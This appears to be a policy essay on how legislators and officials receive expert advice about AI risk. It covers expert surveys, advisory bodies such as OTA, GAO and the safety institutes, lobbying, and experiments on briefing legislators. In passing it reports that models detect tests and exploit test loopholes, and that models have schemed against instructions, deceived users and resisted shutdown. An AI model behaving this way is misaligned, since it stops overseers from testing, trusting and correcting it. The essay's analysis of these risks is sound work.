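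Some sceptics reply that there will be plenty of time to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy was automated, so people would have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues have more faith in decisions made before anyone builds a superintelligence than in chances to stop it afterwards, because it would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. But officials can't use a chance to intervene unless they recognise it, so even if the sceptics are right, somebody in government needs to watch how capable AI is becoming.

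### Why experts disagree about extreme risk

An official who asks several AI experts about catastrophe may get incompatible answers. Field (2025) investigated why in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

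| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

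The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think the risks were overstated and that AI could always be switched off. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own. An official could therefore learn more by asking an expert which view they hold than by asking for a probability.

Many respondents knew little about safety research. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

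That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23. People who think the subject is silly are unlikely to read about it, so the scepticism may have come first. The ten or so safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI safety, were better informed and far more worried than the other participants, and they may account for much of the correlation. Field also gave each participant a short text to read. Some of the texts argued for taking AI risk seriously, but participants' opinions hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause, a good explanation should have had more effect, though a single short text is a weak test.

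Experts also think that present risks, not only future ones, could be catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for a much more familiar problem, people acting on false beliefs. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can make other catastrophes worse, for instance if misinformation stops people from following advice in a pandemic.

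### Measures that serve both aims

Officials don't always have to choose between present-day and advanced AI, because some measures are useful for both. In the AAAI survey, 56% of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety wanted researchers working on short-term and long-term problems to coordinate better.

The first is incident reporting, under which companies must tell a public body when their AI causes serious harm or nearly does. The same system could collect reports of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice and of an AI agent getting around its restrictions. It would help people AI is harming now. It would also give officials a regular count of failures, which they have lacked for advanced AI, and show whether the failures were becoming more serious. Rules based on that count would be less speculative than rules based on forecasts. But incident reports come after the event,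 so they can't be the only protection against a disaster that might happen only once.

The second is independent testing, in which people outside the company examine a model, ideally before its release. Testers can check the same model for biased answers and for help with cyberattacks. In 2023 *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, who on average agreed with all 50 safety practices proposed, including outside audits. Another 41 experts were invited but did not respond, and those who did may have been more likely to favour such practices. Testing has become less reliable as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

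Other measures help with only one of the problems. Removing biased and abusive material from training data may make a chatbot fairer, but Swoboda and colleagues note that on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Even measures that help with both problems require choices about money and staff. A testing team with two weeks to examine a new model has to divide that time between discrimination and cyberattacks.

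## Who advises officials on AI, and in what role?

An official without the time or training to judge AI depends on advisers, and advisers have different ideas of what their job is. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles:

- A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to decide what to do with them. Geoffrey Hinton worked roughly like this for decades, before leaving Google in 2023 to warn the public about AI.
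- A science arbiter answers factual questions from officials. The Pentagon asked JASON whether the breakthroughs needed for AGI had happened, and JASON said that generally they had not.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular course of action, as Mark Beall did when he told a House committee that superintelligence might call for a treaty.
- An honest broker sets out the possible courses of action and leaves the choice to the official. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service do this when they list Congress's options without recommending one.

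Advisers move between these roles, sometimes within one document. JASON answered a factual question and then made a judgement about money by recommending modest spending on AGI. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio urged senators to regulate AI, and he also chairs an international review that recommends no policies. Pielke accepts open advocates but warns about "stealth" advocates, who present the policy they want as something the science requires.

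Facts alone can settle a decision only when people want the same thing and the facts are fairly certain. In Pielke's example of a tornado, everyone in its path wants to survive, so they only need to know where it is heading. Advanced AI is a much harder case because experts disagree about the facts and officials disagree about how much danger to accept. Even the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 differed widely on how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

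Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, questioned whether anyone can neatly separate facts from policy. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined the scientific committees that advised American regulators on subjects such as pesticides and drugs. She found that scientists and regulators negotiated which questions counted as science. Calling a question scientific gave the scientists more say over the answer.

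One example is the computing threshold that the European Union's AI Act sets for the most heavily regulated models. Negotiators lowered it tenfold between November 2023 and the final text. Although the threshold looks like a technical measurement, the right number depended partly on how many companies the negotiators wanted to regulate, so it could not have been determined by experiment.

### Advice inside Congress

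In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees often took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with its own staff, to give members early warning of what new technologies might do. The OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

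OTA took most of a decade to win both parties' trust. *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists essay by Erica Goldman, reports that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the senior Republican on the governing board had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board, which had equal numbers from each party, then stopped choosing staff and expert panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. OTA was a good example of Pielke's honest broker because its panels brought together experts who disagreed and its reports gave options instead of recommendations.

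Congress nevertheless stopped funding OTA in 1995. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described it as widely praised for its impartial advice but little known to the public. Critics said that it duplicated other bodies' work, took too long, cost too much and served only a few members. Some also found its reports biased. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* attributes the closure to a political pledge to cut congressional staff. Goldman blames a lack of demand, saying that too few members had ever used the office.

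The last two explanations fit together, since a party that has promised to cut staff will start with an office few members would miss. Cost was probably a pretext, or at most a minor reason, since OTA had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million. The complaint about slowness is more serious, especially for AI. If an office had begun an 18-month assessment of AI agents in early 2025, much of it would have been out of date by the time it was published.

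Goldman draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who argued that advice affects decisions only if it is salient (relevant to what officials are deciding), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (produced by a fair process). They also found that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others". OTA's balanced panels and long reviews earned it credibility and legitimacy, but may have made its reports less useful to members of Congress who had to vote soon.

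The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gradually took over some of OTA's work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science and technology team. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), that team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, which is close to OTA's old size. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024 and also writes two-page explainers.

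Congress has more in-house expertise than people who regret the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment sometimes suggest, although the team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) also covers subjects as varied as gene editing and space travel. Demand for that expertise looks weak, as staff from only 59 members' offices, about one in nine, attended a recent series of GAO talks. GAO works mainly on what Congress requests, so it may do little on AGI unless Congress asks. Taxpayers fund GAO and it has no product to sell, but its analysts can't normally examine models that companies are still developing.

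On 29 October 2026, five House members introduced a bill to bring back OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. One of them, Sean Casten, admitted that he knows much more about energy than about cybersecurity or gene technology, in a statement from Representative Don Beyer's office, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and companies for up to a year.

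The two-week limit responds to the old complaint about slowness. Two weeks is enough to explain what an AI agent is, but probably not to assess whether AI will soon automate AI research. The bill doesn't say how much money the office would get. The most recent request, made by 34 representatives for the 2026 financial year, was for $6 million, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. OTA's 1995 budget was worth $37 million in 2019 prices, so an office given $6 million would start with less than a sixth of that. Similar bills have failed, and this one will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

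The Federation of American Scientists is an advocate on this subject. Its chief executive endorsed the bill, and on the same day the federation published another essay, *I Want My OTA* (2026), which argues that Congress shouldn't have to rely solely on "the sparknotes from a salesman" to understand technology. Bartlett made nearly the same complaint in 1963.

### Proposals for a select committee

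A select committee on AI would increase demand for advice by giving some members a reason to learn about AI, along with staff and the authority to call witnesses. The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, where Beall testified in 2025, discussed superintelligence at a hearing when no other committee was clearly responsible for the subject.

In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). The November elections made the idea more practical, because Democrats expected to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two contenders for majority leader to consider a select committee "that has the power and resources" to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Senate Democrats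 were by then debating how to act quickly in the new Congress (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* proposes a committee of both houses to deal with the danger of automated AI research.

Hickenlooper wrote that the committee would complement existing ones, which may reassure members who fear losing influence. But he also hoped it would help make Democrats "the party Americans trust" on AI. Republicans may not want to join a committee with that purpose, and OTA's experience suggests that advisers gain trust when neither party controls them. A select committee would still need outside expertise, since joining one doesn't teach members how AI works.

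### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

In the defence policy act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress also ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff head this group of senior officials, which is supposed to assess how AI will develop, including the possibility of AGI, and what the armed forces should do about it.

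The committee has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. No public report had appeared by early December 2026, so outsiders can't yet judge its work. The people who make the assessment will also have the authority to act on it, which is a clear advantage over a study like JASON's. However, they may hesitate to predict developments that would make their own programmes look obsolete.

### Government testing bodies

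Two government bodies try to find out for themselves what the most capable models can do. One is Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce that the government started with £100 million, and was called the AI Safety Institute when it began in November 2023. It has hired researchers from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its researchers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily a user can get around the model's safeguards.

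The UK's AI Security Institute has examined some models before their release, which gives ministers information that no university or think tank could give them. This access depends largely on the companies' cooperation, so the institute has reason to stay on good terms with them. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so ministers need other advisers on questions such as whether a hiring tool discriminates.

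The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It also started as an AI safety institute and lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The measurements may well be accurate, but the decision to test Chinese models and publicise the results was also political, since the White House had asked for research on Chinese models two months earlier. Jasanoff described this kind of mixture of science and policy.

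Even when a government has a body that tests AI, senior officials may get their information elsewhere. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes who was advising the Trump administration in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models, so it was not a neutral source, although its concerns may have been valid.

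Meanwhile, CAISI's head, Chris Fall, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were each holding technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. One of Cairncross's senior advisers was about to leave, and the White House was losing two advisers from Silicon Valley who had shaped its AI policy. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials who had reason to criticise their rivals. But it suggests that personal trust strongly affected whose advice reached the top, since one source called Bessent "trusted by the private sector".

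### Scientific panels

Bengio's international review is meant to give every government the same account of the evidence. The British government commissioned it, invited Bengio to chair it, and supports its staff. Experts nominated by governments comment on the drafts, but the researchers who write the review have the final say. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the result harder for a government to disown later.

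When experts disagree, the review describes the range of opinion. Its 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw it as a very serious risk with a modest chance of happening. This represents each group fairly but gives officials little help in deciding which to believe. However, a single agreed probability would have hidden a real disagreement.

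In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years and speak for themselves, not for their governments. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

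The UN's rules cover who may be on the panel in much more detail than how members should settle disagreements. The UN seeks a balance of regions and of men and women, and requires members to declare conflicts of interest. This should make the panel's work easier to accept for governments that distrust a process begun in London. But the panel may deal only with non-military AI, so it can't advise on some of the uses that worry defence ministries most.

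Both panels summarise existing research, so they are good sources on what most specialists accept but lag behind recent developments. In late 2025, Bengio's team tried to reduce this lag by publishing two short updates between its annual editions.

### Companies

AI companies know things that no other adviser does, including what their unreleased models can do and how much computing power they plan to buy. They brief officials at their own expense, usually through government relations staff. They have little reason to volunteer information about their failures or evidence that their products are less useful than advertised.

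The best count of their access to British ministers comes from campaigners on the other side, lgonza and a co-author, who went through government transparency records from October 2024 to December 2025 for a 2026 forum post. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft, and the post recommends giving ControlAI more money. The writers declare this conflict of interest.

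| October 2024 to December 2025 | AI industry and its supporters | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related meetings with ministers, all departments | At least 530 | About 1 |
| AI-related meetings at the technology department | 314 | 0 |
| Organisations with recorded access to ministers | More than 50 | 1 |

At the technology department, the pair counted 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside the industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all the non-industry voices together. These numbers don't quite match, because a ratio of 8.7 to 1 would imply about 244 industry voices, well below 314. Perhaps some meetings fitted neither category or included several organisations, but the imbalance is large whichever figure is used.

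The count is less informative about influence. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and many of these meetings may have been about data centres or government contracts, not the future of AI. The records also leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers or ordinary MPs. ControlAI mostly tries to meet MPs and peers, so the comparison makes it look more excluded than it is. The post gives most of these warnings. The records are public, so someone without a stake in the result could repeat the count.

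A company can shape lawmakers' discussion of AI without mentioning policy. At a 2026 House meeting on the subject, members' enthusiasm and worry both depended on information from companies. Representative Eric Burlison praised a panellist's company for using AI to automate its factories, calling it "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen", and later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, other members were openly worried by what Anthropic had disclosed about its Mythos model.

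### Think tanks and campaigns

Think tanks have more time than officials to read research, and they can bring together people who wouldn't otherwise meet. On 18 September 2025 about 80 people gathered in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. They came from government, universities, companies and research organisations such as RAND. The Federation of American Scientists organised the forum with the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for it and later funded the survey of national security practitioners.

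The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could be dangerous, but differed on what AGI was. One speaker described millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments unsure what was true. A third said AGI would be able to "automate the process of automation".

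Participants also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Some warned against basing policy on any date, while others pointed out that expert forecasts had been getting shorter. The group therefore looked for "no-regrets" measures, which would be useful whether AGI came soon or late. This is a sensible way to brief officials, because experts may never agree on a date.

The forum took place under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to say who said it. This lets officials speak freely, but readers can't tell whether a worrying claim came from a general or a campaigner, or check how broad the agreement was.

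The report's summary lists six policy options, including better testing of models, more war games and a central office to coordinate work on AI risk. All six would have the government do more about advanced AI, so a member of Congress who thought AGI too distant to deserve attention, a view the report mentions, would find no option to support. By contrast, when the Congressional Research Service wrote about OTA, it included taking no action among Congress's options. The six proposals may all be good, but a list like this is closer to advocacy than to honest brokering.

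The report names two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, who were already among the most concerned about AI. Lieu had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction and, according to lgonza, was the only sitting legislator in the world to do so before ControlAI began its campaign. An event like this can help such members develop their ideas, but it is less likely to reach colleagues who have never thought about AGI.

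Campaign groups try to reach those colleagues directly. By May 2026 ControlAI's team of about three British policy advisers had held more than 160 meetings, mostly with parliamentarians, and asked them to sign a statement. The statement distinguishes narrow AI from advanced AI more clearly than many government documents do. It praises "specialised AIs" for helping science and medicine, then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Many experts would accept only that such systems "could" do so. ControlAI is open about wanting binding regulation, so legislators know to ask someone else for the opposing case.

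### Fellows with outside funding

Outside organisations pay some of the advisers who work in the offices of members of Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. TechCongress does the same for people with technical backgrounds. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places fellows who specialise in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

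In 2023, Politico reported that Horizon depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends much of its money on reducing catastrophic risks, and whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Horizon's director denied that the programme promoted any policy. Politico later reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had supported a group of AI fellows whom the AAAS placed in Senate offices.

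A fellow may write the memo a senator reads before a hearing, suggest witnesses and help draft a bill. This gives the fellow more regular influence than a witness who testifies for an afternoon. Funders can affect the advice without giving instructions, because paying for fellows who specialise in catastrophic risk, or for fellows who know the industry well, makes that kind of expertise more available than others.

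But without fellows, many offices would have no one who understood AI, and a fellow can at least explain where experts disagree. The fellow also works for the member, who can ignore the advice. Publishing who pays each office's fellows would help. The proposed Congressional Office of Technology would face a similar problem if it borrowed scientists from companies, because the scientists would probably expect to return to their employers within a year.

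### China's Politburo study sessions

China's Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, holds regular "collective study sessions" on subjects the leadership considers important. A specialist lectures, members discuss the lecture, and Xi Jinping gives a speech. At least two sessions have been on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured in April 2025.

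This solves the problem of demand, since Politburo members are unlikely to be too busy to attend. State media then publish a summary of Xi's speech, from which officials throughout the country learn what to work on. In April 2025 Xi called for self-reliance in AI and its wide use in industry. He also said that AI brought risks "never seen before", and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

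The party chooses the subject and the speaker, and the public learns much more about Xi's conclusions than about the lecture. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Zheng changed anyone's mind or gave expert approval to a policy the leadership had already chosen. An American lecturer could more easily tell a committee it was wrong, but would reach only the members who attended.

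## Do briefings change what legislators think or do?

Most claims that briefings work come from the people who give them. Two sets of field experiments provide better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the information legislators received. One was about AI but measured only whether offices clicked on links or joined a webinar. The other measured support for real bills, but its main results are about bills on military veterans. The fullest record of briefings on advanced AI comes from ControlAI's campaign in Britain, which had no comparison group.

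### Emails to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets American state legislators interested in AI policy. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, inviting them to a December webinar. Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails contained a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, only background on the think tank. Each type had two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics.

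In their summary of the work, Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well, with legislators of both parties.

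These percentages are relative, and neither the paper's abstract nor the public summary gives the absolute rates. A 34% rise could mean going from 3 responses per 100 offices to 4, or from 30 to 40. The survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues went out in the same month, and only about 2% of offices completed it. That suggests the absolute rates were low, although clicking a link takes much less effort than filling in a survey. The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the rise may just mean that people prefer a link to something worth reading.

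Offices engaged more in well-resourced legislatures, with full-time staff and long sessions, and also in states with little previous experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most but are harder to reach by email.

The summary calls stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment didn't measure persuasion. A staff member could click on the story about Williams, read it and keep the same opinion of facial recognition. Attention can even increase while support falls. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

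The emails were also about AI as it was in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The story about Williams had a real victim and an obvious remedy, which a story about AGI would have lacked. The experiment therefore shows that a legislator's office will respond to a good email about AI, but it is weak evidence of how the office would respond to one about future AI.

### One-page briefings on real bills

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured something closer to a decision. Zelizer spent two years in an American state legislature, which the dissertation doesn't name, and worked as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs. In the main experiment, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills and drew four at random for each of 76 legislators. Almost every briefing took place in person and one to one. (One legislator took hers by phone while driving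 to the Capitol.)

A one-page report guided each discussion. It set out the current law, the problem, the bill's solution and the cost. For example, one bill would have exempted military training courses from the credit limit on a public scholarship, because students who took them could exceed the limit and lose two semesters of funding. The exemption would have cost more than $200,000 a year.

Zelizer then checked public records to see which bills each legislator cosponsored, or formally added their name to. Every legislator was briefed on some bills and not others, so differences in personality or party could not explain the result.

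| Outcome | Not briefed | Briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsored the bill, all 16 bills | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Cosponsored the one badly drafted bill | 78% | 62% |
| Voted for the badly drafted bill | 93% | 76% |

Briefings raised cosponsorship by 5.4 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10 points), which Zelizer describes as an increase of over 60%. This figure probably understates the effect on ordinary bills, because nearly half of all cosponsorships went to the badly drafted bill, where briefings reduced support. Zelizer's counts imply that cosponsorship of the other 15 bills rose from about 3.6% to 9.9%. That is still only about 18 additional signatures from 283 briefings.

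The result for the badly drafted bill is the most encouraging in the study. The bill's sponsor admitted the error and later corrected it, but only after the briefings, which had criticized the bill. Legislators who had heard about the flaw were more hesitant to support the bill, which suggests they were responding to the content of the briefing and not just being polite to the intern. However, the evidence is thin. Only about 21 legislators were briefed on this bill, and the gap in votes was three or four people. Zelizer also singled the bill out after the fact, which makes a chance finding more likely.

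The briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely supported the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average record of supporting the sponsor, cosponsorship roughly doubled, from 5.1% to 10.7%. In the journal version of the study, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) warns that better information can polarise a legislature, because the briefings helped likely supporters make up their minds but did not convince the others.

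Most members of this legislature shared an office suite with a colleague. When only one of the two received a briefing, it affected the other nearly 80% as strongly as a direct briefing would have, but only for bills that reached a vote of the full chamber. In a separate experiment, first-term members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills as a group. Support for those bills rose, especially among members outside the sponsor's party. A group discussion may therefore persuade people whom a private briefing would not.

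Advanced AI is a much harder subject than veterans' affairs. Few politicians want to be seen opposing veterans, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented a veterans' group. Zelizer worked for a trusted group inside the legislature and had its leaders' approval. Someone who briefs a legislator on superintelligence will probably come from outside, and an AI company may tell the legislator the opposite the next day. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a well-known, divisive policy. But the study does show that some legislators hold back from supporting a bill because they don't know enough about it, and that about half an hour with a well-prepared person can matter.

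### What ControlAI told British politicians

Leticia García Martínez, an adviser at ControlAI, gave 140 first briefings on the dangers of superintelligence between September 2024 and February 2026. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 126 were with politicians and 14 with staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. Most of the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

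*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how a briefing worked. It lasted about 45 minutes and opened with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. García Martínez handed over the list of signatories and explained who some of them were, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies. The list was meant to make politicians ask why such people are worried, instead of asking for proof as they would if a campaigner told them that AI could kill everyone.

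The adviser then explained that developers train AI models instead of programming each ability, and understand little of what happens inside them. The adviser also described experiments in which models had schemed against their instructions, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public uses them. García Martínez also brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release.

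García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple jobs such as drafting a speech. One staff member said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Politicians were very surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so. One assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project. Others doubted that governments could control advanced AI when they had failed to remove harmful videos from the internet.

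At the end, García Martínez asked for a signature on ControlAI's statement. MPs and staff who saw a draft had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures.

### What the signatures measure

lgonza and a co-author report that about 48.5% of the politicians ControlAI met went on to sign. The rate leaves out anyone who already supported the campaign before the meeting, and anyone who signed without one. That is a reasonable way to calculate it, but it also means that many signatures had nothing to do with a briefing. If the rate applies to between 140 and 160 first meetings, briefings led to about 70 to 80 signatures. The other 50 or so people, around two in five signatories, must have signed by email, for example, or before the briefing began.

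The rate would have been lower if the briefings had reached a random group of politicians. At first García Martínez looked for people who had shown an interest in AI, and later, supporters introduced their colleagues. Even when ControlAI wrote to people cold, those who agreed to a meeting were presumably more curious or more worried than those who ignored several emails. Some might have signed after reading one page. The campaign began by contacting all UK lawmakers, according to a post by ControlAI's head (Andrea, 2026), and lgonza estimates that the signatories were about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure is too low as a measure of the briefings, since most politicians never had one, but 48.5% is too high to use as a forecast for the rest of Parliament.

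The overall rate also rose, from about one in three in May 2025 to nearly one in two a year later. For the average to rise that much, the later meetings must have led to signatures at almost twice the earlier rate, unless some people from the early meetings signed late. The briefings may have improved with practice, but politicians could also see by then that dozens of colleagues had signed, which made signing less risky. García Martínez reports that support became much easier to win after the first 40 or 50 names. She also credits outside causes, such as public anger about sexualised deepfakes.

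García Martínez calls a public signature a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a politician understands the issue and cares about it. She has good reason to trust signatures more than compliments, because politicians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, and signing a statement about extinction carries some risk of ridicule. But the statement's first sentence only reports what scientists and company heads have said, so a politician could sign it without sharing their fear. Some may have signed mainly because they wanted the government to keep its promise to regulate powerful AI. A politician could also care about the issue without understanding it, and ControlAI did not test what anyone knew before or after the meeting.

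Signing a statement about AI risk also doesn't predict what a politician will do. US Representative Ted Lieu signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023. By 2024 he was co-chairing a House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models. "I would need to know what is the threat," Lieu told Politico, as quoted in the forum post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. The same article reported that more members had begun to question whether the models were so dangerous, after months of talks between the task force's other chair and IBM and its allies. Briefings may well have changed minds in the direction the industry wanted, but the timing alone can't prove it.

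lgonza and the co-author, both allies of ControlAI, also compare the campaign with eight others and rank its speed of recruitment at or near the top. Much depends on what one counts. Their evaluation gives the campaign sixteen months to reach 125 names, starting in December 2024, but García Martínez was already briefing politicians that September. On the earlier date, the rate falls from nearly eight names a month to about six. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, won over 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after a longer campaign, with peers and members of other legislatures making up the rest.

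The People's Pledge had the support of public opinion, much of the press and Boris Johnson, whereas ControlAI had a small team, no contacts in Parliament and a subject that most politicians had never considered. Given those disadvantages, gathering 125 names was an achievement. But comparing how fast the two campaigns recruited can't show whether the people who signed learned anything.

### What followed

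Parliament discussed superintelligence more after the campaign began. On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on whether advanced AI would remain "safe and controllable", according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. Three weeks later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Foster also thanked ControlAI and remarked that this was the second debate on the subject within a month.

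ControlAI clearly helped, but so did others. In his question, Lord Fairfax quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about AI systems that might evade human control. The House of Lords Library, which serves all peers, had written its own briefing for the January debate. A peer who spoke about loss of control might have learned about it from any of these sources, or might already have been worried and found ControlAI a useful source of material.

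The government did not change its policy. The minister argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

The campaign came closer to changing the law with an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed it on 18 March 2026 with the group's help and the backing of 11 MPs from three parties. The amendment, printed in full in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The emergency had to involve a security or operational failure caused at least partly by AI, and a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption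 to essential services. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

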